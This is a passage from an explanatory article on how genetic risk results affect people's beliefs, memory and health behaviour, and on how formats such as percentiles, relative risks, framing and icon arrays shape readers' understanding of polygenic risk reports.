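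The researchers told people, at random, either that they had a genetic predisposition to depression or that they did not. Some of those told they had it then watched a short video explaining that many genes contribute to depression, that genes can be switched on and off, and that experience and surroundings also matter. Everyone then rated how well they expected to manage their bad moods in future.

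People told that they had the predisposition were less confident than people told that they didn't. The video removed this effect completely.

Ahn's remark to Yale Scientific that "we basically created depression in three minutes" is an exaggeration, since what changed was people's confidence that they could cope. It is also unclear how much of the gap in confidence came from the bad news, because all three groups the magazine describes received a result. Good news may have raised the comparison group's confidence, much as it produced "genetic invincibility" in the obesity experiment. The video may have encouraged people generally instead of correcting what they thought about their test.

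A genetic result can also change how people remember their own past. Lebowitz and Ahn (2017), in *Testing Positive for a Genetic Predisposition to Depression Magnifies Retrospective Memory*, gave sham tests to 288 Americans and then to another 599. Participants then rated how depressed they had been over the previous two weeks. Those told they were predisposed to depression generally reported more symptoms. The two weeks were already over when they got the result, so it must have changed what they remembered or how they described it. Some participants in the comparison groups were told they were prone to a different disorder, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to bad news in general.

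This matters because doctors diagnose depression largely by asking about recent symptoms. A patient who has looked up her genetic risk might describe the same two weeks more negatively and receive a diagnosis she would not otherwise have been given.

The news may have led some people to recognise symptoms they had been playing down, but a later study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In *Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms* (Ahn, Bitran and Lebowitz, 2020), people read about a character with mild depression and then about another with more severe symptoms. In three experiments, readers who had learned that the first character was genetically predisposed to depression were more likely to remember that character's symptoms as severe. Because they were recalling someone else's symptoms, the result can't be explained by people recognising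 their own. The researchers think people treat having a gene for a disorder as almost the same as having the disorder, which fits Dar-Nimrod and Heine's idea that people see a gene as marking out a kind of person.

Real results have caused less trouble. 23andMe's *Does Knowing You Have a Genetic Risk for Depression* (2025) describes a study of over 900 of the testing company's customers. Researchers measured depression and anxiety before the company released a polygenic score for depression, and again up to six months after customers viewed their scores. They found no clinically meaningful difference between people who viewed the score and people who didn't, even among those with an earlier diagnosis of depression or anxiety.

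The company has an interest in this finding, and its customers chose whether to see their results, so people who expected to take the news badly may have stayed away. The study also measured symptoms, so it can't rule out a loss of confidence like the one in *Blue Genes?*. But if genetic news permanently inflated people's memory of their symptoms, a symptom questionnaire should have detected it. The memory effect may fade or be too small to matter clinically.

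*Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* describes another group who could see a real result, for a variant of a serotonin gene. Two-thirds asked for it, and of those, 92% were pleased they had and none regretted it. People with the higher-risk result gave higher estimates of their own lifetime risk of depression than the others did. Researchers now question whether this gene affects depression as previously thought, so some of these volunteers may have raised their estimates for no good reason.

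### What people do after a high-risk result

*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands et al., 2016) pooled 18 trials in which some people received a DNA-based estimate of their risk and others received a different kind of estimate or none. The trials covered diseases whose risk people can reduce, such as lung cancer and type 2 diabetes. An odds ratio above 1, or a difference above 0, means that people who got the genetic estimate behaved more healthily.

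| Behaviour | Trials | People | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 6 | 2,663 | Odds ratio 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| Diet | 7 | 1,784 | 0.12 standard deviations | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | −0.03 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.08 |

None of these effects is clearly different from zero, although the effect on diet comes close. Genetic information also had no detectable effect on motivation, depression or anxiety. Opposite reactions to high-risk and low-risk results could have cancelled out, so Hollands and colleagues also compared the two groups where they could, and found no clear difference.

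This counts against both the claim that genetic tests motivate people and the idea that high-risk results make people stop trying. But it doesn't prove that test results have no effect. Hollands and colleagues rated most of the evidence as low in quality. If 10% of smokers quit without genetic information, the confidence interval for smoking is compatible with about 6.5% to 13% quitting with it.

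One of the better trials is reported in *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, which Hollands and colleagues included in their review before its publication. Researchers in England gave 569 healthy adults lifestyle advice, in some cases with a genetic estimate of their risk of diabetes. Eight weeks later they measured physical activity objectively rather than by self-report. Activity rose by 0.85 kJ per kilogram of body weight per day more in the genetic group than in the group given advice alone, with a confidence interval from −2.07 to 3.77. That interval excludes 4.1, the difference the trial was able to detect.

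Smaller trials have had mixed results. In *Impact of recognition of genetic information related to BMI*, researchers gave 65 of 100 young adults their results for three genes linked to body weight. The 36 with high-risk results then ate more fat and fast food, but they also exercised more. With so few people and so many measurements, either change could be due to chance. *Changes in anxiety and depression levels and meat intake* reports no improvement in diet among people who believed their genetic risk was high, and the researchers conclude that information alone is not enough.

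The meta-analysis of 27 trials described earlier found no significant effect on diet or exercise, and newer trials of polygenic scores haven't changed that conclusion. People may respond more when the remedy is a pill, which a doctor can prescribe in one conversation, than when they have to keep choosing what to eat. In the MI-GENES trial, Kullo, Jouni and colleagues (2016) told 203 American adults their risk of coronary heart disease, adding a genetic score for about half of them. Over the next six months, 39% of those who learned their genetic score started taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, compared with 22% of the others. Diet and physical activity did not differ between the groups.

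Men in a British screening study behaved in much the same way. For *The psychosocial impact of receiving a polygenic risk score*, Hogben, Hainsworth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them, including 14 whose risk scores for prostate cancer were in the top tenth. Three recalled being shocked or strongly affected by the news, but the feeling soon passed. None of the 18 reported changing his diet, exercise or other habits, and one asked, "What can I do about it?"

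He was probably right, even if he sounded fatalistic. As Hogben and colleagues note, the evidence that diet prevents cancer is weaker for prostate cancer than for colorectal cancer. The useful response to a high score was screening, and the high-risk men they describe were screened. Four men said that other diagnoses, such as diabetes, had made them want to change their diet or habits. Someone who exercises to control his blood sugar hasn't given up on his health, even if he wouldn't exercise to prevent prostate cancer.

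These interviews had no comparison group, and the men were all White Europeans aged 55 to 69 who had volunteered for a screening study. By the end, the study had found cancer in eight of the 14 men with high scores, which could have changed how they remembered the original letter.

### Why beliefs move and behaviour doesn't

The laboratory studies and the trials can both be right. In the laboratory, an experimenter gives someone a stark message, such as "you carry the gene", and measures her reaction immediately. A real customer reads that her risk is 1.3 times someone else's, and researchers ask about her diet months later, when she has had other things to think about.

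Wang and colleagues measured both an intention and an outcome. They randomly assigned people to one of four groups, and 696 completed the trial. Three months later, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they intended to lose at least ten pounds in the next six months.

| Information given | Average intention to lose weight |
|---|---|
| None | 3.06 |
| Lifestyle risk only | 3.26 |
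| Genetic and lifestyle risk | 3.26 |
| Genetic risk only | 3.37 |

People who received only their genetic risk intended to do more than people who received nothing, but the groups did not differ in self-reported weight.

Even the rise in intention may have had little to do with genetic risk. Compared with people who got no information, those with a high-risk genotype scored 0.30 points higher on intention and those with a low-risk genotype scored 0.33 points higher, though the second figure is less certain. If fear of a high-risk genotype had caused the rise, the low-risk group should have changed less. Perhaps any personal result about obesity makes people think about their weight.

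Small effects shrink further at every step from belief to behaviour. Suppose that a result changes someone's belief by half a standard deviation. Suppose also that a full standard deviation of belief changes intention by 0.3, and a full standard deviation of intention changes behaviour by 0.5. The effect on behaviour is then:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075 standard deviations

A trial would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. The six physical activity trials that Hollands and colleagues pooled had 1,704 people in total. The figures in this example are invented, but they show how an experiment could find a sizeable change in belief while no trial of behaviour detected an effect.

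Law, Sultan and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing the communication of genetic risk for cardiometabolic diseases*, criticise how researchers interpret these null results. When people don't change their behaviour, researchers often conclude that they felt their risk was beyond their control. But in the 189 sources that Law and colleagues drew on, people who felt more in control did not reliably behave more healthily. Law and colleagues think the field assumes that patients will hear a risk, reason about it and change their lives accordingly. But patients may already have a view of their risk from watching their parents grow old, and their family and surroundings also affect what they do.

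### Saying how large the risk is

Relative risks make it easier to read genetic risk as destiny because they don't show how many people never get the disease. "Your risk is 1.3 times higher" could describe a rise from 1% to 1.3% or from 60% to 78%. Suppose 30 of every 100 adults without the FTO variant are obese. With a relative risk of 1.3, about 39 of every 100 adults with two copies will be obese. From these counts, a reader can see that 61 of them are not obese, and that 30 of the 39 cases would be expected without the variant.

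The same calculation would have helped the men with high prostate scores. About 1 in 8 British men get prostate cancer by age 80, and Hogben and colleagues put the risk for men in the top tenth of scores at at least three times the average. Tripling 1 in 8 gives 3 in 8, which is a serious risk, but five in eight men would still not get the disease. One of the men described himself as in "the top 10% of the people that would more or less get it", but added that a high score didn't mean he would.

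Giving a reader her absolute risk can correct her belief about how large it is, but she can accept that her chance is 39% and still think it is fixed. So the test report also has to include what can change that risk.

### Showing what can change the risk

The obvious remedy is to list what a person can change beside what she can't. This has a good factual basis for diabetes. In *Effects of Genetic Risk on Incident Type 2 Diabetes and Glycemia*, people in a lifestyle programme lost more weight than controls at the same level of genetic risk, by 1.2 kg at low risk and 1.5 kg at high risk. Their blood sugar two hours after a glucose drink was also better than the controls' at both levels. LDL cholesterol fell more than in the control group only among people at low genetic risk, but the difference between the risk groups could be due to chance.

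There is less evidence that telling people such things makes them act. In Wang and colleagues' trial, people who saw their lifestyle risk alongside their genetic risk did not intend to lose more weight than people who saw only their genetic risk. *Paving the way to better population health through personalised nutrition* describes over 1,900 employees of health and technology companies who bought a genetic test at a discount. Although they thought lifestyle could affect their risk of diseases such as type 2 diabetes, about six months later they were eating as much fat and exercising as much as before.

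Advice may work better when it is specific to the result. The same article contrasts these employees with people who did cut down on salt after learning that they had a gene variant that makes it more harmful. But even this kind of advice may not need genetic information. Li and colleagues describe a trial of 1,269 Europeans in which people given dietary advice based partly on their genes improved their diet more than people given general advice. People given personal advice that didn't use their genes improved about as much as those whose advice did.

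The list of actions also has to suit the disease. For a man with a high genetic risk score for prostate cancer, the useful action is screening, and dietary advice could mislead him. For a woman with a BRCA1 variant, the list might include surgery. A report on Huntington's disease should not imply that the reader can prevent it.

Emphasising control also has a drawback. Depressed patients in several of the interview studies covered by *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* found a genetic explanation a relief because it made them feel less ashamed and less to blame. If a doctor stresses what a patient can change, the patient may take this to mean that she should have changed it already. The doctor can avoid this by saying that she didn't cause her depression and that treatment can still help.

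### Explaining how genes work

Explaining how genes affect a disease is the remedy for pessimism with the best experimental support. The video in *Blue Genes?* told people that a predisposition doesn't make a disease inevitable and explained why. The depression review describes two related studies, neither of which gave anyone a genetic result. In the first, people with depressive symptoms who attributed them to genes expected the symptoms to last longer and thought recovery less likely. In the second, a video on how gene activity can change made people more hopeful and more confident that they could manage future episodes.

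The second study followed people for six weeks. Its published statistics imply that about 450 people answered at the start and about 250 at the end. If the groups were equal in size, the video raised people's confidence that they could cope by about 0.47 standard deviations at first and 0.42 six weeks later. The effect was surprisingly durable for a short video, although the 200 or so people who dropped out may have been those it helped least. The review doesn't report whether anyone in either study was more likely to start treatment.

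A clinic could use the same approach in a letter about a polygenic score for depression: "Your score adds up many small genetic effects. It does not show that you have depression now, and it cannot predict how long an episode would last. Stressful events also affect your risk. Treatment can help people with high scores. If you have felt low for two weeks, you should see your doctor whatever your score." The last sentence is needed because some readers will mistake a high score for a diagnosis or a low one for immunity.

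### Talking it through

The men in Hogben and colleagues' study valued the phone call that a nurse made to everyone with a high score. One said that knowing someone would ring was "a big relief", because it gave him time to think of questions. That relief is valuable, but it doesn't show that the call corrected any beliefs. Trials also don't show that counselling reliably changes behaviour. Li and colleagues describe a trial of 316 people with familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited condition that causes very high cholesterol. Six months after genetic counselling, those who had received a DNA result were no more likely to follow a low-fat diet than those who hadn't.

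A counsellor, unlike a letter, can find out what a particular patient has concluded. One man with a high prostate score said he hadn't been worried when it arrived "because probably at the time I didn't really understand it". He had thought the result was based on his family history. If the nurse had asked him during the call to explain the result in his own words, she might have discovered his misunderstanding.

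## Choosing words, numbers and pictures

A laboratory can describe the same genetic result in many ways, all of them true, and readers will come away with different beliefs. Suppose that a woman's polygenic score for some disease is in the top 5%. Over the next ten years, 2 in 100 people with scores like hers will develop the disease, compared with 1 in 100 people on average. Her report could contain any of these sentences:

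| What the report says | What she may conclude |
|---|---|
| "Your genetic risk is high." | She will probably get the disease. |
| "Your score is at the 95th percentile." | Her chance of getting it is 95%. |
| "Your risk is double the average." | Her risk is large, though 2 in 10,000 could also be double the average. |
| "Your ten-year risk is 2%." | Her risk is small, and perhaps no higher than anyone else's. |
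| "Your ten-year risk is 1 in 50." | Her risk is somewhat larger than 2%. |
| "98 of 100 people with your score will not get it in the next ten years." | She has nothing to think about. |

The best guide to these choices is the Making Numbers Meaningful review, which collected experiments published up to 2020 that gave patients or the public the same health numbers in at least two formats. It extracted 1,119 findings from 316 papers on probabilities. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compares these findings with 35 recommendations published in 2021 by the International Patient Decision Aids Standards Collaboration, which advises people who write decision aids. The evidence was strong for using icon arrays (grids of figures with the affected ones coloured) and for keeping denominators the same. It was also strong against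 using verbal probability terms, "1 in X" and relative risks, all of which can make readers overreact. The evidence on labels such as "normal" or "high" was weaker. None of the findings contradicted a recommendation.

Evidence counts as "strong" when the better studies agree, even if there are only two of them or the effect is small. Most of the strong evidence is about whether a format makes a risk seem larger or smaller, not whether readers understand the risk correctly. Much of the evidence on remembering numbers and calculating with them is weak or contradictory. In *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (2025), Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for every purpose, so a writer has to decide what the reader should be able to do.

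### Words or numbers

European drug leaflets use a fixed scale for side effects. "Common" means that between 1% and 10% of people are affected, and "rare" means between 0.01% and 0.1%. Readers take both words to mean much higher risks. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of research on medicine leaflets, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Their average estimate for a "common" side effect was 34.2%, compared with 8.1% when they saw the equivalent number. For a "rare" one it was 18.0%, compared with 2.1%. Estimates were much more accurate with numbers, though 2.1% is still about twenty times the top of the official range for "rare".

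In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) count 12 high-quality findings that the official European words for risks make them seem larger than the official numbers do. The scale itself is part of the reason, since it uses "common" for something that happens to 3 people in 100, and few people would call that common. The effect of other words is harder to predict, and they sometimes make a risk seem smaller than numbers do.

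Even experts who use a word in their work may disagree about what it means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that people who use Scottish avalanche warnings took "likely" to mean anything from below 10% to 100%. Of 19 professional forecasters, 10 put it at 50% or less, and one thought it could mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Forecasters and users agreed quite well on average, but an individual skier's reading could still be far from the forecaster's. The researchers suggest that some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high. Doctors may do the same when they call a 2% chance of cancer "high", because the word expresses how much the risk matters as well as how large it is.

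Vague words may be particularly misleading in a personal result. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020) asked 141 Dutch people who had had cancer to imagine choosing chemotherapy. The researchers described some side effects as common or very common, and others as common or very common in people like the reader, such as men of his age with advanced colon cancer. When the description contained only words, people gave higher and less accurate estimates for the personalised risks. When it also contained a number, such as "10 out of 100", the difference disappeared. The numbers were the same for both kinds of risk, so only the personal wording could have caused the difference. A polygenic score is also personal, which is a good reason not to report it in words alone.

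The case for words is that they give the gist of a result, which is often what people remember and is enough for many decisions. Words can also be easier to take in when there is a lot to compare. In one study that Ancker and colleagues include, people who were shown several methods of birth control found verbal labels easier to understand than percentages.

Most of the evidence suggests that people prefer numbers, or numbers with words, to words alone, although they are often said to prefer words. Eight of 13 findings showed this preference, three showed no clear preference and two favoured words. Most writers can use both. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 decision aids. All of them used phrases such as "small chance", but 49 had at least one section with no numbers.

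When a writer gives a probability in both words and numbers, the number should probably come first. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment with four versions of the same probability. People who read "unlikely" or "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to think of outcomes at the very end of the range, or even ones that never happen. Answers from people who read "20% chance (unlikely)" fell about equally above and below the correct one.

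Words can also hide differences between risks. On the European scale, 1 in 100 and 2 in 100 are both "common", so a report that used the scale for the woman with the high score would leave out the difference between them, which was all her test had found.

### Percentages, counts and "1 in X"

Counts are easier to understand than percentages in problems like the mammogram puzzle, where counts from one group show the base rate. A single "2 in 100" doesn't have that built-in advantage, because it is just another way to write 2%. Many guides still recommend replacing percentages with counts, and *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, states that people consistently find "X out of 100 people like you" easier to understand than a percentage.

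For a single probability, experiments show little difference between percentages and counts out of 100 or 1,000. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that the two formats make a risk seem equally large. Studies disagree about which format makes the number easier to find or remember, and in one of the better ones people did best with percentages. But Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, report strong evidence that people can work out the difference between two risks more easily from counts with a round denominator than from percentages.

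Counts also have a practical advantage, because it is hard to write "2 of 100" without saying what the 100 are. Many writers still leave out the time period. Of the 198 decision aids, 143 mentioned the group the numbers described, but only 68 gave the time frame.

"1 in X" is the count to avoid. In 16 of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues discuss, it made a risk seem larger or more worrying than the same risk in another format. It also makes comparisons awkward, because readers have to remember that a larger X means a smaller risk (1 in 100 is less than 1 in 50).

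The "1 in X" format can also influence decisions about money. Pighin (2023) reports four online studies in which 1,039 people received £1 and then chose between losing part of it for certain and risking all of it. When the average loss was the same, as with a sure loss of 5p and a 5% chance of losing the whole pound, people were less willing to gamble if the chance was written as "1 in X" than if it was written as a count such as "5 in 100". The effect vanished when one option was clearly better. The format may therefore matter most when a decision is close, as it often is when people choose whether to have a diagnostic test after a borderline result.

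Giving every risk the same denominator makes calculations easier. For a pregnant woman of 40, the chance of Down syndrome is 1 in 50 before the blood test and about 1 in 6,000 after a negative result. Her doctor could tell her that it has fallen from 120 in 6,000 to about 1 in 6,000. This is clumsier, but she can see at once how much the chance has changed.

Extra decimal places are rarely worth including. In a large experiment that Ancker and colleagues rate highly, people remembered whole percentages best, and each added decimal made recall worse. People also trusted a figure most when it had no more than one decimal. The Swedish breast cancer reports described earlier gave some women a ten-year risk of 1.19%. "About 1%" or "about 12 in 1,000" would be better, and both are safer than "about 1 in 100" because the "1 in X" format has its own problems.

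### Absolute and relative risk

An *absolute risk* is the chance of an event in a stated group and period. A *relative risk* is one group's chance divided by another's. For the woman with the high score:

- Absolute risk = 2 in 100 over ten years
- Relative risk = (2/100) / (1/100) = 2
- Absolute difference = 2/100 − 1/100 = 1 percentage point, or one extra case per 100 people

As the FTO example showed, a relative risk alone doesn't tell a reader how large her risk is, but relative figures are more persuasive than absolute ones. If a drug halved her risk, her doctor could tell her that it "cuts the risk in half", or that it lowers her ten-year risk from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found 17 comparisons of relative and absolute figures. In 14 of them, people were more inclined to act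 when they saw the relative figure, and the other three showed no significant difference. The least persuasive of the common formats is the *number needed to treat*, the number of people who must take a drug for one of them to benefit. Here it is 1 / 0.01, so 100 people like her would have to take the drug for ten years to prevent one case.

These experiments don't prove that the relative figure misleads people, since "from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100" may instead make them underrate a useful drug. But readers given both absolute risks can work out their chance of benefiting as well as the relative figure, and they can't work out that chance from the relative figure alone. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker also report that people do basic calculations about risk more accurately with absolute figures. A writer who wants to inform should therefore give the absolute risks first, and can then add a relative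 figure such as "twice the average".

Most writers of decision aids seem to have accepted this, since 157 of the 198 aids gave absolute risks and only two gave relative ones. Genetic reports give absolute risks less often, partly because researchers usually use relative measures of how well a polygenic score predicts disease.

A writer can also make an absolute risk look larger or smaller by choosing the period it covers. If the woman's risk stayed at 2% in each decade, her risk over forty years would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, compared with about 4% for someone with an average score. The ten-year and forty-year figures are equally accurate, but a woman of 35 may care more about the forty-year ones. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, people preferred to have both ten-year and lifetime risks.

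The wording of a risk increase also affects how much people worry. In two studies, people worried less about a drug's side effects when they read how many patients would have the problem anyway and how many more would have it because of the drug than when they read two totals. For the woman with the high score, this wording would be "1 in 100 people get this disease within ten years. Among 100 people with your score, one more would get it." This shows her how much of her risk she shares with everyone else. It may also make the score seem unimportant, which is fair when the extra risk is 1 in 100 but would not be for a BRCA1 variant, which adds much more risk.

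### Getting a disease or staying free of it

If 2 in 100 people with a given score get a disease, 98 in 100 do not. Psychologists call the choice between such statements *framing*. A loss frame gives the chance of the bad outcome and a gain frame gives the chance of the good one.

The same genetic effect looks very different in the two frames. In the loss frame, her score doubles the number of cases, from 1 to 2. In the gain frame, it lowers the number of healthy people from 99 to 98, or about 1%.

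People tend to think an event is more likely when they are told the chance that it will happen rather than the chance that it won't. Ancker and colleagues saw this effect in all 11 findings about good events, such as a treatment working. The evidence is less consistent for bad events, such as a disease or side effect, where four findings showed the effect and four showed none. The wording also changes what people say they would do. They are more willing to choose a treatment when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

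The simplest way to present a risk fairly is to print both numbers: "2 of 100 people with your score will get the disease in ten years, and 98 will not." Only 10 of the 198 decision aids did this. The experiments mostly compared one frame with the other, so they can't show how well the combination works, but printing both adds only a short clause and lets readers consider either side. Readers don't seem to mind which frame they get, so a clinic can't detect a framing problem by asking whether patients liked the leaflet.

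### Pictures

A full icon array for this result has 100 small figures, two of them coloured. A second array, for people with average scores, has one coloured figure. The two arrays look almost the same, so they give a fair impression of a difference of one person in 100.

If the designer leaves out the unaffected figures, 98 in one grid and 99 in the other, the reader sees two coloured figures beside one, and the risk looks doubled. This has the same effect as giving only the relative risk. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that showing only the affected people makes the difference between two risks look larger and makes people more inclined to act on it. A bar chart whose axis stops at 2% has the same effect.

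The review rates the evidence for single risks as "strong", but under its own rules the findings should count as only moderately consistent. Five high-quality findings show that a risk seems larger when the picture leaves out the unaffected people, but another five, of moderate quality, show no difference. Still, none of the ten found that leaving them out makes a risk seem smaller, and there is no good reason to do so.

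Researchers have also compared full icon arrays with numbers:

- A risk tends to seem smaller in an icon array than as a number, though nearly as many findings show no difference.
- Adding an array to a count such as "4 in 100" doesn't change how large the risk seems.
- Adding a picture to the numbers makes it easier to calculate the difference between two risks.
- It isn't clear whether adding an array helps people find or remember the number, because the five studies disagree.

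The strong evidence for icon arrays is mostly that they avoid exaggeration. There is weaker evidence for the common belief that pictures help people remember their risk. Arrays may also affect decisions in a way that perceived risk doesn't predict. Benda and colleagues report moderate evidence that people are more inclined to act on a difference when they see a pair of full arrays than when they see numbers alone.

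In two good studies, people remembered a risk better when the grid used human figures instead of blocks, although the shape didn't affect how large the risk seemed. Scattering the coloured figures at random, which is meant to show that nobody knows who will be affected, made little difference to perceived risk. In one study, people estimated the proportion more accurately when the coloured figures were grouped together. Interactive graphics have not changed how people perceive a risk, so a clinic with a small budget can print the grid on paper.

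Bar charts are the main alternative to icon arrays, and people tend to prefer them for comparing two risks. A bar chart with its numbers printed on it also helps with calculations. However, two studies found that the same risk seems larger when shown as a bar than as an icon array. Neither format works well for very small risks. An icon array showing a risk of 1 in 6,000 would need 6,000 figures, and few readers would find the coloured one.

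### Averages, labels and stories

The woman may not realise that 2 in 100 is above average unless she is also told the average. The effects of adding the average are hard to predict. Ancker and colleagues found 15 studies of whether it changes how large or worrying a risk seems, and about half of those studies found no effect. Adding the average doesn't appear to make people better or worse at answering questions about their own risk.

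An average can also distract people from their own risk. In one high-quality study that Benda and colleagues describe, researchers told some people their risk was above average and others it was below average, although both groups had the same risk. Those who thought their risk was above average attached more importance to how well a drug worked. But a drug that prevents half of cases lowers a person's risk from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 whether the average is 1 in 100 or 4 in 100.

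A polygenic report should still include the average, though with care, because the score only measures how a person compares with it. Without the average, a reader can't tell how much of her risk has to do with her genes.

Labels have a similar problem. In one experiment, adding "normal" or "positive" to a test result made people react more strongly in the direction the label suggested. But labels such as "low" and "moderate" may help people notice that 4% and 7% are different. Each finding rests on only one or two studies. Labels also divide a gradual scale into steps. In a mock report for coronary artery disease, a score at the 94th percentile was labeled "somewhat increased" risk and one at the 95th "significantly increased" risk, though people with those scores would have nearly the same chance of disease.

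Comparisons with unrelated dangers, such as car accidents, seem to make no difference, and none of the 198 decision aids used them. Stories have more effect. In three of four studies, readers who were given the probability of a side effect thought it more likely if they also read stories about people who had suffered it. A testing company that puts one patient's cancer story next to a 2% risk is therefore likely to raise readers' estimates of that risk.

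### What readers made of polygenic reports

Companies and researchers have not agreed on how to report a polygenic score. *Design and user experience testing of a polygenic score report* (Brockman, Petronio and colleagues, 2021) compared nine existing reports from seven organisations. Some gave an absolute risk, others a percentile, an odds ratio or a z-score, and one gave no number. The reports also used different colours and words for the same level of risk.

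The researchers then designed the mock heart disease report mentioned above. It placed the reader's score on a bell curve, with a scale running from green for low risk through grey to red. A flag on the curve gave a verbal category, a percentile and an odds ratio. Ten American adults each read a version with a score at the 5th, 56th or 95th percentile and then talked about it for up to an hour.

Everyone found the colours intuitive, and people used the verbal categories to sum up what they had learned. Most understood the bell curve, but one person thought the height of the curve showed the amount of risk, so the hump in the middle, where most people are, seemed to mean the highest risk. The same person also wrongly thought the result took lifestyle into account.

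The odds ratio confused many participants. One with an odds ratio of 1.1 felt that it made the risk "twice as much as somebody else", and another asked whether 0.4 was "supposed to be a high number". Brockman and colleagues removed the odds ratio. They kept the percentile, which people said was familiar, and replaced the red and green with cooler colours less associated with danger and safety.

A second set of interviews, published in 2022, casts doubt on the decision to keep the percentile. Researchers in Boston showed mock reports to 25 patients and 21 primary care clinicians. Of the 21 patients who discussed the percentile, 12 were confused by it, and many of them took it for the chance of getting the disease. One patient reasoned that the 99th percentile was almost 100, so the person was bound to get it. Two clinicians made the same mistake, and one of them read the 75th percentile to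 mean that 75 of 100 people would get cancer.

This mistake would lead the woman in the top 5% to believe her risk is 95% when it is 2%. No other format in the table at the start of this section lends itself to such a large error.

The two studies may disagree because they recruited different people. Brockman and colleagues found their ten readers through a website for product testers, and nine had been to college. In the Boston study, nine of the 25 patients had inadequate health literacy. Nine patients understood the percentile, and seven of them were highly numerate. People can also be familiar with percentiles from school tests and still misread one. Both samples were small, but some doctors make the same mistake, so the choice of sample is unlikely to explain it.

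The Boston researchers also compared two report designs. The *binary* report stated only whether the patient was at high risk, meaning above the 95th percentile. The *continuous* report showed the patient's percentile on a bell curve. Of the 25 patients, 23 preferred the continuous report, as did 17 of the 21 clinicians. Patients wanted to know their exact number and wondered why anyone would keep it from them.

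This preference is not evidence that they understood the continuous report, since its main number was the one that confused most of them. But the binary report had problems of its own. Patients often took "not high risk" to mean "low risk", and some thought the 95th percentile cut-off was their own score. The first mistake could matter a great deal. Suppose that 10,000 people take the test, with the risks in the running example:

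- 500 people are in the top 5%, and 10 of them (2%) get the disease within ten years.
- 9,500 people are "not high risk", and 90 of them (0.95%) get it.

Nine in ten cases would occur among people who had been told they were not at high risk.

Patients and clinicians both wanted absolute risks, which neither design included. Many clinicians tried to work them out by multiplying the odds ratio by how common the disease was. This is nearly right for a rare disease but not for a common one, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 1 in 8 men get prostate cancer, the odds are 1 to 7. An odds ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 7, which is a risk of 30%. A doctor who multiplied 1 in 8 by 3 would tell his patient that the risk was 37.5%.

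Clinicians also differed in what they would do with the same report. A few had a rule of thumb based on the percentile, and one would do "a little more something" for anyone above the 50th, which is half of all patients. Some planned to use a high percentile to push reluctant patients into a colonoscopy. This might well work, for the same reason that relative risks persuade people, but a patient who agrees because he mistakes the 99th percentile for a 99% chance of cancer has not made an informed choice.

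Doctors' approval is not enough to show that a report is clear. Ramsay, Brooks and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 Australian doctors who had used polygenic cancer reports in trials (*GP perspectives on genomics in primary care*). The doctors found the content and format useful for explaining risk, but the interviews couldn't show what their patients believed after those explanations.

The simplest improvement is to replace the percentile with an absolute risk. Patients who want an exact number still get one, and it is the number they thought they were getting. Laboratories don't have a full risk model for every disease, but the Boston researchers argue that a simple estimate based on age and sex may be better than none. The woman's report could then read:

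"Of 100 people of your age and sex with a genetic score like yours, about 2 will get this disease in the next ten years and 98 will not. Of 100 people with an average score, about 1 will get it and 99 will not."

Two grids of 100 figures could go underneath. If the laboratory also has to print the percentile, it should add that this is her rank among other people, not her chance of getting the disease. Nobody tested that sentence in either set of interviews, but a clinic could do so in an afternoon by showing it to 20 patients and asking what their chance is. If one reader in five still mistook the rank for a probability, the chance that all 20 would answer correctly would be about 1 in 100 (0.8²⁰).

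## Showing how uncertain the probability itself is

"About 2 of 100 people with a genetic score like yours will get this disease" sounds equally reliable whether the laboratory followed 50,000 such people or 50. A reader can tell from it that she may or may not be one of the two, but not that the true figure might be 1 or 4 in 100.

Suppose two women each hear from their doctors that they have a 20% chance of developing a disease within ten years. The first woman's figure comes from data on tens of thousands of people like her. The second woman's doctor has two small studies, one estimating the risk at 10% and the other at 35%, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the lower figure is right. The weighted average is also 20% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35%).

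If both women have to decide today whether to take a preventive drug, 20% is the best figure for each of them. But new evidence can change the two estimates by different amounts. Suppose researchers follow ten more people like each woman, and four of the ten get the disease. The first woman's risk is still 20%, but the second woman's rises to 33% by Bayes' rule, because four cases in ten would be very unlikely if the risk were only 10%. She therefore has more reason to ask for another test, or to put off a decision she can't reverse.

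Trevena and colleagues call the randomness of who falls ill *aleatory* uncertainty, and the lack of knowledge behind the estimate *epistemic* uncertainty. Writers usually show epistemic uncertainty as a range, such as "20%, and probably between 10% and 35%".

### Where the doubt comes from

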